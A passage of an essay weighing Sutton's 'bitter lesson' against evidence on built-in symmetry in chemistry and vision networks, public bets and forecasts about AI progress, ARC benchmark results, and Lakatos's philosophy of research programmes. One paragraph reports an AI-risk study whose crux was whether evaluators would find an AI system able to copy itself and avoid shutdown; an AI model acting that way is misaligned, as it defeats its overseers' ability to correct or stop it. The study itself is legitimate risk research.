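The factor of 13 refers to arithmetic operations, not training time. Two networks with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the software for the equivariant one was less efficient. In the worst case, this would erase most of the equivariant network's advantage. Brehmer and colleagues counted operations because better software could reduce the delay, but a laboratory that rents chips by the hour today has to pay for the extra time.

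The fitted laws also don't settle which network would do better with far more compute, so Sutton could accept every measurement and still expect the standard transformer to win. The standard transformer's exponent is slightly larger, so if both formulas held indefinitely, the curves would cross at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest run in the experiment. But the uncertainty ranges for the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the equivariant network might have the steeper curve and never lose its lead.

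### Molecules without built-in rotation

Several successful chemistry systems have dropped built-in rotational symmetry. *Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (Wang, Elhag and colleagues, 2023) used a general-purpose network to predict conformers, the three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take, by generating each atom's position directly. Earlier programs relied on rotational symmetry or the angles around bonds that can twist.

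Torsional Diffusion, the best earlier program, closely matched 72.7% of the known shapes in a collection of drug-like molecules. The new program matched 79.4% with 13 million parameters, 84.0% with 64 million and 84.7% with 242 million. Wang and colleagues suggested this might be a "bitter lesson" moment for their field.

This comparison is good evidence against the particular knowledge built into Torsional Diffusion, which depends on rule-based chemistry software that failed on 25 of 102 very large molecules. It is weaker evidence against symmetry, because the two programs differ in many other ways. The new program also had some accidental help from its training data. Its accuracy fell when the team turned each training molecule in a different direction, which suggests that the simulations behind the data had left the molecules in similar orientations. When the team turned every molecule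 to a new orientation on each training pass, a larger network recovered most of the lost accuracy, so symmetry was still useful, but extra parameters could replace most of its benefit.

AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, is the best-known case. Its predecessor used an equivariant module to place the atoms. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) found that AlphaFold 3 didn't need this symmetry and left it out to keep the system simple. They had already seen that removing most of the old module's complexity made only a modest difference. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* explains that AlphaFold 3 instead randomly turns and shifts its inputs during both training and use.

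AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor, which shows that a system can be very accurate without built-in rotational symmetry. But its designers also changed how it generated structures, how it processed related proteins and what it trained on, so the comparison doesn't show whether removing the symmetry improved accuracy.

The same caution applies to results that favor building in symmetry. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) put an equivariant module back into a system of this kind. The resulting system produced accurate and physically possible structures for 85.2% of cases in one benchmark, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. But the team's company, Genesis Molecular AI, also added a large synthetic data set and a new training schedule, so this comparison can't show how much the symmetry contributed.

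### Forces between atoms

Researchers have run closer comparisons on interatomic potentials, programs that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. These programs replace quantum-mechanical calculations that are accurate but very slow. Rotating the atoms should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces in the same way.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular structures:

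| Network | How it treats rotation | Exponent for compute | Cut in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing | Must learn it | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in, using simple arrows | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 60% |

Here the networks with more built-in geometry gained more from extra compute, so the gap widened as budgets grew. This is the opposite of what Sutton's argument would lead one to expect. The order was the same when the team measured compute in hours on identical chips instead of operations. Augmentation kept the plain network from overfitting when it trained repeatedly on 1% of the data, but it did not make the network's curve steeper, and eSEN's lead continued to grow.

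Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also differ in how they describe the atoms. Every version of eSEN is exactly equivariant, yet its exponent improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it more detailed geometric features. They also left out ordinary transformers, which had become unstable at larger sizes.

That omission mattered. In the same month, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters on the same family of data. They had it predict rough values before exact ones, which may have made training more stable. With the same data and compute, its accuracy was competitive with an equivariant network's. It also learned some physics. In its early layers, attention between atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance, as electrical forces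 do.

In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) compared PET with eSEN, the winner in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment. PET applies a transformer to the surroundings of each atom and has to learn rotation from data. On a benchmark for discovering materials, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN scored 0.925. On a molecular benchmark, PET had smaller energy errors for all seven groups of molecules and smaller force errors for five. PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and the team estimates that the total compute was about the same.

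These results are compatible if Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's plain network was a weak example of its kind. But Bigi and colleagues didn't measure how PET's error changes with compute, so eSEN might still overtake it with more compute. They also averaged PET's predictions over many rotations for the materials benchmark, which manually restores some of the symmetry, although this mattered for only one of the measures.

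### Which symmetries a network can learn

PET learns rotational symmetry, but its designers built in other symmetries. Bigi and colleagues explain this choice by estimating how many altered copies of a structure a network would need in training. They assume the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can rotate to any point on a sphere with an area of about 200 square ångströms. Covering the sphere with one copy for each patch of 0.1 by 0.1 ångström takes about 20,000 copies.

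| Change that should leave the energy the same | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Taking the mirror image | 2 |
| Rotating the atoms | About 20,000 |
| Shifting the atoms within a repeating 10-ångström cube | About 1 million |
| Listing 30 neighbouring atoms in a different order | About 3 × 10³² |

Learning rotation from data is practical because a large data set already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. No data set could cover every ordering of 30 atoms, and nearly all modern networks for this task are built so that the order of the atoms doesn't matter. Even Kreiman's network has this symmetry without having to learn it, because a transformer treats its inputs as an unordered set unless designers add information about position. Sutton's advice to leave symmetries to learning is therefore reasonable for rotation but unworkable for ordering, at least when the learning relies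 on augmentation.

Learned symmetry also remains inexact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored many networks on how closely their predictions matched rotational symmetry. Networks with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98, while PET and other networks that had to learn it scored close to zero. A low score doesn't mean a network's predictions are poor. According to *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026), recent work has found that errors caused by imperfect symmetry are negligible compared with the networks' other errors.

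Small symmetry errors can still matter in some calculations. Bigi and colleagues describe a form of titanium whose atoms are in an unstable but perfectly balanced arrangement. In an equivariant network the forces cancel exactly, so the simulated crystal keeps that arrangement. PET's forces leave a tiny imbalance, and the crystal collapses into a different one. This may help a chemist looking for stable materials, but a chemist who wants to study the balanced form has to impose the symmetry separately.

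### Convolution against vision transformers

Image recognition provides a longer record of such comparisons, and the apparent winner has changed. Convolutional networks are designed to treat an object similarly wherever it appears in a picture, while vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches, have to learn most of this from data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced vision transformers, found that they needed only a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids of the two were slightly better when compute was limited, but their advantage vanished as the networks grew, as Sutton would predict.

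The convolutional networks in that comparison were ResNets, an older design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated the convolutional design and found that it matched or beat a leading vision transformer of similar size, even after training on a large data set. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained modern convolutional networks on about four billion labelled pictures. The largest network needed about 110,000 core hours on Google's chips and labelled 90.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. They estimate that comparable vision transformers would need 120,000 to 130,000 core hours on the same chips to reach 90.2–90.3%.

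The transformer results came from other papers, which used a slightly smaller image dataset, and the convolutional networks had been designed for these chips. A difference of 10% or 20% in compute therefore means little. But the two- to fourfold advantage reported for transformers in 2020 had disappeared, and much of it had probably come from comparing them with an old convolutional network.

Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data matter more than the choice between two sensible designs. Their result supports Sutton's view that compute is important, but not his view that built-in knowledge eventually hinders progress, since convolution did no visible harm at the largest budget they tested.

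Networks can also learn the shift symmetry that convolution builds in. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how much the outputs of hundreds of trained image networks changed when a picture moved very slightly. Larger and more accurate networks generally followed the symmetry more closely, whatever their design, and many vision transformers followed it more closely than convolutional networks did. Convolution guarantees the symmetry only for shifts by whole pixels. When a picture moves by half a pixel, other steps in the network, such as shrinking the image, distort the fine detail.

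Gruver and colleagues' results support Sutton's claim that general methods can discover symmetries on their own. But they show only a correlation between accuracy and symmetry, and better training may have improved both. Large networks also don't always learn symmetries. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* found that some large networks had learned to treat mirror images correctly while others of the same design had not, and the amount of training data alone didn't predict which ones had.

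### Why true knowledge might not help

In the essay *The Bittersweet Lesson* (2025), Miles Cranmer offers a possible explanation for the conflicting evidence: built-in structure may make a network harder to train. This could explain why removing a fact from a network might improve it, even though the fact is true.

A true constraint can make the right answer harder to find, even though it never rules that answer out. It should shorten a search that examines every possible network, but training doesn't search that way. Training changes the parameters in small steps that mostly reduce the error, and a constraint may forbid the networks that training would pass through on the way to the right one. Similarly, someone solving a sliding-tile puzzle under the rule "never move a tile that is already in place" may have no way to reach the finished picture, although the picture itself obeys the rule.

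Lippmann and Hamprecht report that several teams have found equivariant networks difficult to train at large sizes without careful tuning. They add that the right settings are less well known than those for ordinary networks.

Another possible explanation is hardware. Chips for AI are fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, the blogger chaitjo argues that transformers for generating molecules do well because this "hardware lottery" lets them train for many more steps on the same budget.

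Measurements can help separate the two explanations, because an equivariant network held back by hardware should do well per operation but badly per hour, while one held back by training should do badly on both measures. In Brehmer's experiment the equivariant network did better per operation but lost much of that advantage when compared by time, which fits the hardware explanation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's equivariant networks did better on both measures, so neither problem was serious enough to hold them back. PET needed more passes through the data than its equivariant rivals, the reverse of what Cranmer's explanation predicts, and it caught up because each pass took little compute. So far these comparisons favour the hardware explanation, though they cover only a few networks, and the teams that found equivariant networks hard to train may have been using different ones.

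Under both explanations, the drawback of built-in structure may be temporary, since engineers can improve training methods and chips. Researchers could test Cranmer's explanation by loosening the symmetry during training and restoring it at the end. If the resulting network beat both the one that kept the symmetry throughout and the unconstrained one, the symmetry itself would be useful, and the drawback would come only from its effect on training.

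### From symmetry to other kinds of knowledge

Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the evidence on rotation as conflicting and advise against a blanket rule for or against building it in. They cite experiments in which augmentation was more accurate when data was scarce, but equivariant networks, which have the symmetry built in, improved faster as data grew. In Brehmer's experiment, by contrast, the equivariant network's lead over the unaugmented one was largest when data was scarce, and augmentation only closed that gap. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a winner for every possible problem, but these results conflict even on closely related ones.

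Results on symmetry may also have little bearing on language, which has no comparable exact symmetry. The closest equivalent for language is the comparison of LSTMs with transformers, where transformers had fewer built-in assumptions about language and gained more from extra compute.

Most of the knowledge in Sutton's examples is also less reliable than the fact that molecules can rotate. A rook is usually, but not always, stronger on an open file, and a pronunciation dictionary leaves out some of the ways people speak. Suppose a speech recogniser can only use pronunciations in its dictionary, and the dictionary is wrong for 1% of spoken words. The dictionary may help a lot while the recogniser gets 10% of words wrong. But however much compute its designers add, the recogniser can't reliably get its error rate below about 1% unless they let it override the dictionary. An exact symmetry imposes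 no such limit, so an experiment on rotation could show a lasting advantage for built-in knowledge even if a similar experiment on pronunciation would not show one.

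## Do forecasts, bets and surveys decide the matter?

People who disagree about the long run may also disagree about how likely something is to happen within a few years. If they write down their probabilities beforehand, the outcome favours one of them. But their probabilities may differ only because one of them expects faster progress. Suppose one researcher thinks ever larger neural networks will write a bestselling novel by 2030, and a colleague thinks a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic rules will. Both might give "AI will write a bestseller by 2030" a probability of 70%, and the book's success would favour neither of them. A third researcher, who also believes in larger networks but expects slow progress, might say 10%, so the forecasts would reflect how fast each person expects progress to be rather than which method they favour.

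### Alexander's five predictions

In 2022 Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about whether language models like OpenAI's GPT-3 would learn to reason reliably as they grew. Marcus offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and his co-author Ernest Davis unrestricted access to its next model, GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined the bet on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, because he also expected them to find such failures.

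Alexander pointed out that GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and made fewer mistakes. He saw no reason to assume that the improvement would stop before human level, though he was "close to 50-50" on whether scale alone would be enough. Marcus answered in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that failures after such a large investment were evidence, though not proof, that researchers should consider alternatives. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

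Alexander then made five predictions of his own. The table gives his probabilities and those implied by Marcus's reply.

| Prediction | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model will appear that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | No figure |
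| The first system that most people call AGI will be a descendant, in some important way, of the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | No figure |
| It will also get there without people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems of Marcus's kind | 66% | 20% |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

Marcus objected to the wording of the second and third predictions. He doubted that "deep learning based" excluded anything serious, since it could describe a hybrid in which deep learning was only one of a dozen mechanisms. He saw a similar problem with "descendant", because both sides could claim to have been right if the first AGI were half language model and half Cyc, a large collection of hand-written facts and rules. The objection is fair, especially for "descendant", since almost any likely AGI would contain some deep learning.

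He accepted the last two as bets. Alexander's figures for AGI are nested, so they imply a 10% chance of a system that doesn't descend from deep learning, 24% of a descendant with symbolic systems added, 26% of one that needs some other new paradigm, and 40% of one that needs none. If AGI arrives without a paradigm shift, the evidence will favour Alexander by 4 to 1, because he gave that outcome 40% and Marcus gave it 10%. If AGI needs a shift, the evidence will favour Marcus by only 1.5 to 1, because he gave that outcome 90% and Alexander gave it 60%. These bets do compare research strategies, but nobody can settle them until most people agree that AGI exists.

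The first prediction has come true. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called OpenAI's September model "pretty impressive" and noted that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". The prediction about practical reasoning runs until 2030. Alexander had put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. A current model would very probably beat a ten-year-old on those questions, but Alexander and Marcus never agreed who would decide what counts as an embarrassing error.

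Marcus also made a promise that tests scaling more directly. He said he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if GPT-10 were just like GPT-3 but bigger, and could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. The promise covers how the model is built as well as what it can do. But developers have since added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and much else, so no such model exists. To test the promise, a company would have to spend a huge sum on a model without these additions.

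### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made a more precise bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. These include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, mastering almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

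At these odds, Brundage breaks even on average only if AI has a 10 in 11 chance of success, about 91%. Marcus's side of the bet is favourable at any lower chance, so his acceptance is very weak evidence of what he believes, and the two men warn readers not to infer his views from the odds. Soon after the bet began, 54 people in Metaculus' online forecast *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

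The bet has about a year left. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. That count looks too low, at least for video games, where AI has recently overtaken typical human players on a test of unfamiliar games. Turning published proofs into a form that software can check also looks within reach, since AI systems now write such proofs themselves. But the terms are strict, as a later clarification requires a system to convert every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

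Three of the tasks are writing prize-worthy books, writing prize-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-level discoveries. For Brundage to win, AI must do at least one of these, even if it does all the others. He could point to AI's recent proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science here and how much people helped.

The outcome of the bet doesn't depend on how the successful system works. If a neurosymbolic hybrid does eight of the tasks in 2027, Marcus loses even though his advice about research was right. Brundage loses if a scaled-up language model doesn't do them until 2029, even though scaling worked. *2025 in AI predictions* records another of Marcus's forecasts, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count he was right, but that forecast too was only about the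 speed of progress.

### The ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC tests to measure how well a system learns something new. In the early versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In 2024 Chollet and a co-founder launched a contest with $1 million in prizes. ARC Prize (2024) described the contest as an experiment to find out whether AGI needs new ideas.

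At first the results suggested that it does. The best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. Entries on a separate leaderboard, which allowed the largest language models and 1,000 times the compute, made similar progress. The 2025 contest used a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and that the best scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per task.

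Commercial models were ahead by then, but at a higher price. By December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for $2.20 per task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% for $0.81 per task. It scored 54% for about $31 per task when the company Poetiq put it in a "refinement loop", in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and tries to improve it. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that AGI still needed new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning, and expected the next test, ARC-AGI-3, to require new ideas too.

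ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. Soon after the launch in March 2026, the best models stayed below 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Scores then rose very quickly:

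| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (late 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The late-2026 figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the top contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Anyone who expected these tests to remain hard for AI systems for many years was wrong. It is less clear whether the successful systems are scaled-up general methods or something new.

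The two set-ups for GPT-6 Astra allow a fairly clean comparison because the model is the same in both. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest level of effort, the standard set-up scored 62.7% for $26,098 and the other scored 98.6% for $17,332. The better result cost a third less, so extra compute can't explain the difference. But the gain came from better memory, which isn't built-in knowledge of the games and could help with almost any long task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the same way.

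The rise from under 1% to 62.7% on the standard set-up must come mostly from better models, since memory doesn't explain it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about GPT-6 Astra for outsiders to work out how much of that improvement came from compute, data or new training methods.

Contest entries are more open. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, using an open-source language model and a few chips. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs that might transform the grids correctly, and another agent revises the results. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries a few moves, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The model doesn't train on the test games. Frieder attributes the results to many design, inference and training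 choices rather than any single component.

Small systems have also made progress. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the grids, guided by hand-made pattern detectors, and it scored 13.33% on the public version for $0.000035 per task. That score is far below the leaders' but about equal to that of the third-placed entry of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. So built-in knowledge did well for a tiny budget but fell far short of the highest score, which is roughly what Sutton would predict. When Case and Danger combined their program with the 2025 winner, the combined system scored 31.53%.

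ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions, with logical rules and a shorthand of its own. Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product uses symbolic models of the world. Sutton could also cite the result as support, because he wants systems to discover such representations instead of receiving them from designers. Marcus acknowledges that outsiders don't know how the model works, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's engineers deliberately trained it to use symbols.

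Frieder's system shows that even the bets Marcus accepted could end in a dispute. In 2022 Marcus said it would be a paradigm shift if the field moved from only scaling models to using a language model as one part of a larger system, with a memory for symbolic statements that it could read and write. Frieder's agents keep something very like that memory in their files. But Alexander allowed for minor additions such as longer attention windows, and he could call the files one of these. He could also argue that nobody deliberately added a symbolic system, because the model wrote the rules itself.

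Chollet's foundation might not accept the scores as evidence for scaling either. Its 2025 analysis called AI reasoning systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs" (large language models). If so, AI needed at least one new idea to pass the tests, whereas Dario Amodei regards the same development as more scaling. The foundation also warned that models may have seen many similar puzzles in training, because Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour codes though its instructions didn't mention them. It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas. The foundation has always said it would keep making harder tests, so this isn't an excuse made up afterwards. But people could still claim that AGI needs new ideas after an AI got a perfect score on any one of these tests.

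### How fast, and why

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
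|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI can do tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
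| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |

AI has progressed more slowly than some forecasts predicted. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd says most leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Elon Musk was an exception. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted superhuman performance at every digital task by the end of 2027.

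These results are good evidence about speed, but the forecasts aren't independent, since one unexpected acceleration could make them all too low. Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low because he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often aimed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He could have corrected this mistake without knowing what caused the acceleration.

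Todd also forecast the causes of progress, arguing in March 2025 that four would keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more compute at the time of use, and software that lets models act as agents. So far they have. But he didn't say how much each would contribute, so the forecast would look equally successful whether reinforcement learning had produced 10% of the progress or 80%. The forecast has some bearing on strategy, because none of the four is a symbolic system of the kind Marcus favours. But agent software often lets a model run programs and check its answers, and Marcus could count that as a symbolic component.

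An AI system's success in mathematics can leave open which research strategy produced it. OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results in October 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had revealed nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. The system might be a step towards AGI, he wrote, or it might combine synthetic data and the proof-checking language Lean in a clever way that has no use outside mathematics. The proofs are correct however the system produced them, but a laboratory that wants to repeat the success still doesn't know whether it needs more chips or a better proof checker.

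Fast progress can still count against someone who predicted a slowdown for a particular reason. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the wave of mathematical results that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was badly wrong about the date. If OpenAI's system relies on a language model alone, he was also wrong about what language models can do, but if it depends heavily on Lean, its proofs support his case for hybrid systems.

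### When near-term questions don't help

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic way of turning a long-run dispute into short-run questions. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a test that both sides accept. The participants were 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

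In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group worried about AI catastrophe and a group of sceptics looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would change their minds the most. They found few good ones. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find dangerous abilities in an AI system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The worried group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

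The groups agreed about much that people usually argue over. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The institute traced part of the disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group gave more weight to such arguments, and to the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

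This study was about risk, and the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the 5% figure doesn't carry over to research strategy. But the dispute over the bitter lesson has a similar structure. Sutton's supporters and critics often agree about the next few years but disagree about what happens after that, and they start from different assumptions about how far a historical pattern will extend.

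The institute also found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, which limits the conclusions Todd's scoring can support. The superforecasters' poor record on recent progress is a reason to trust their next short-term forecasts less, but the sceptics in the collaboration could have expected all of that progress and still thought catastrophe very unlikely.

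### What researchers believe

In a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result is a useful record of what researchers believed at the time, and it contradicts the idea that nearly everyone in the field had accepted "scale is all you need".

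The survey is much weaker evidence about whether the respondents were right. They could reasonably disagree about what "current approaches" included. Someone who counted reinforcement learning and long reasoning might answer differently from a colleague who was thinking only of larger pre-trained models, even if both expected the same future. Researchers may also have a stake in the answer, because most of them produce new ideas.

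Todd describes another survey, from December 2024, of over 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations that describe how fluids flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. An error of nearly 28 years is a good reason to discount AI researchers' other predictions about dates. It doesn't show that the 76% were wrong about scaling, since the early solution could have come from a new idea as easily as from more compute.

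### Predicting experiments

Most of these predictions distinguish only between optimists and pessimists. The bet with Brundage, the forecasts Todd scored and the survey question about mathematics are all about what AI can do by a certain date. The promise about GPT-10, the AAAI question and the last two of Alexander's predictions are about method. Of these, Alexander's two predictions come closest to a fair test because both men gave probabilities. But the predictions have no deadline, and the two men might not agree on what counts as a paradigm shift.

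Supporters of scaling and supporters of hybrids could do better by predicting the results of an experiment. Suppose a laboratory trained one model with ten times the usual compute, and another with the usual compute plus a symbolic memory designed by people. Before seeing the results, each side would state its probability that the larger model would do better on a new set of reasoning problems. If a supporter of scaling said 70% and a supporter of hybrids said 25%, a win for the larger model would favour the first by 2.8 to 1, and a win for the hybrid would favour the second by 2.5 to 1. The laboratory could finish within a year or so. General optimism about AI would matter much less, because faster progress overall wouldn't by itself make either model more likely to win. The result would apply only to that memory and that amount of compute, so the two sides would need to repeat the experiment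 at several sizes before they learned much about the long run.

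## How should research effort be divided while the question is open?

Experiments like these would take years, and laboratories have to spend next year's budget before the results arrive. Physicists and chemists face the same difficulty when they choose between rival theories on incomplete evidence, and several philosophers of science have proposed ways to handle it.

### Lakatos's test

Imre Lakatos judged research programmes instead of single theories. By a research programme, he meant a series of theories that share core claims. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core claims and change one of their other assumptions. If a planet strays from its expected orbit, for example, a follower of Newton keeps the law of gravity and looks for another planet that might be pulling on the first.

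Lakatos thought it was often reasonable to keep a theory despite contrary evidence, since every theory faces some. He called a programme progressive if its new versions predict facts that its rivals don't, and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if they predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes two of his examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, and it came back. Marxists predicted that workers under capitalism would become poorer, and when living standards rose, they explained the failure with a theory of imperialism.

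*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) compares types of model, such as neural networks, with Lakatos's research programmes. A researcher committed to neural networks can blame a bad result on too little data or compute and keep using them. But a type of model isn't a theory and makes no predictions by itself, so anyone who applies Lakatos's test to AI has to look at what the supporters of each type predicted.

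Supporters of scaling made at least one good prediction early. In their paper on the 2012 ImageNet contest, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". (GPUs are graphics chips that also train neural networks quickly.) The prediction came true, although many vision researchers had doubted that huge data sets were worth collecting. The later move from pre-training to reinforcement learning counts in the supporters' favour only if they predicted it. Otherwise they were repairing their theory after the fact, as Marxists did with their theory of imperialism.

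Supporters of built-in structure also have a mixed record. They expected networks with built-in symmetry to do well with few examples, and in Brehmer's experiment those networks did. But Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge helps at first, so this result doesn't favour them over him. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's finding that such networks gained more from extra compute is stronger evidence for built-in structure, because Sutton would not have expected it. When ordinary transformers then matched some of these networks, supporters of symmetry could blame chips and training methods. That is also a repair, unless it leads to a new prediction, such as that symmetric networks will outperform ordinary transformers once engineers write faster software for them.

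### How long to wait

Lakatos gave no rule for when to abandon a degenerating programme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* points out. Paul Feyerabend thought this was a fatal gap. Failing programmes sometimes recover, so funders who drop them at once will lose some that would have succeeded. But without a time limit, scientists waiting for a recovery can always ask for longer.

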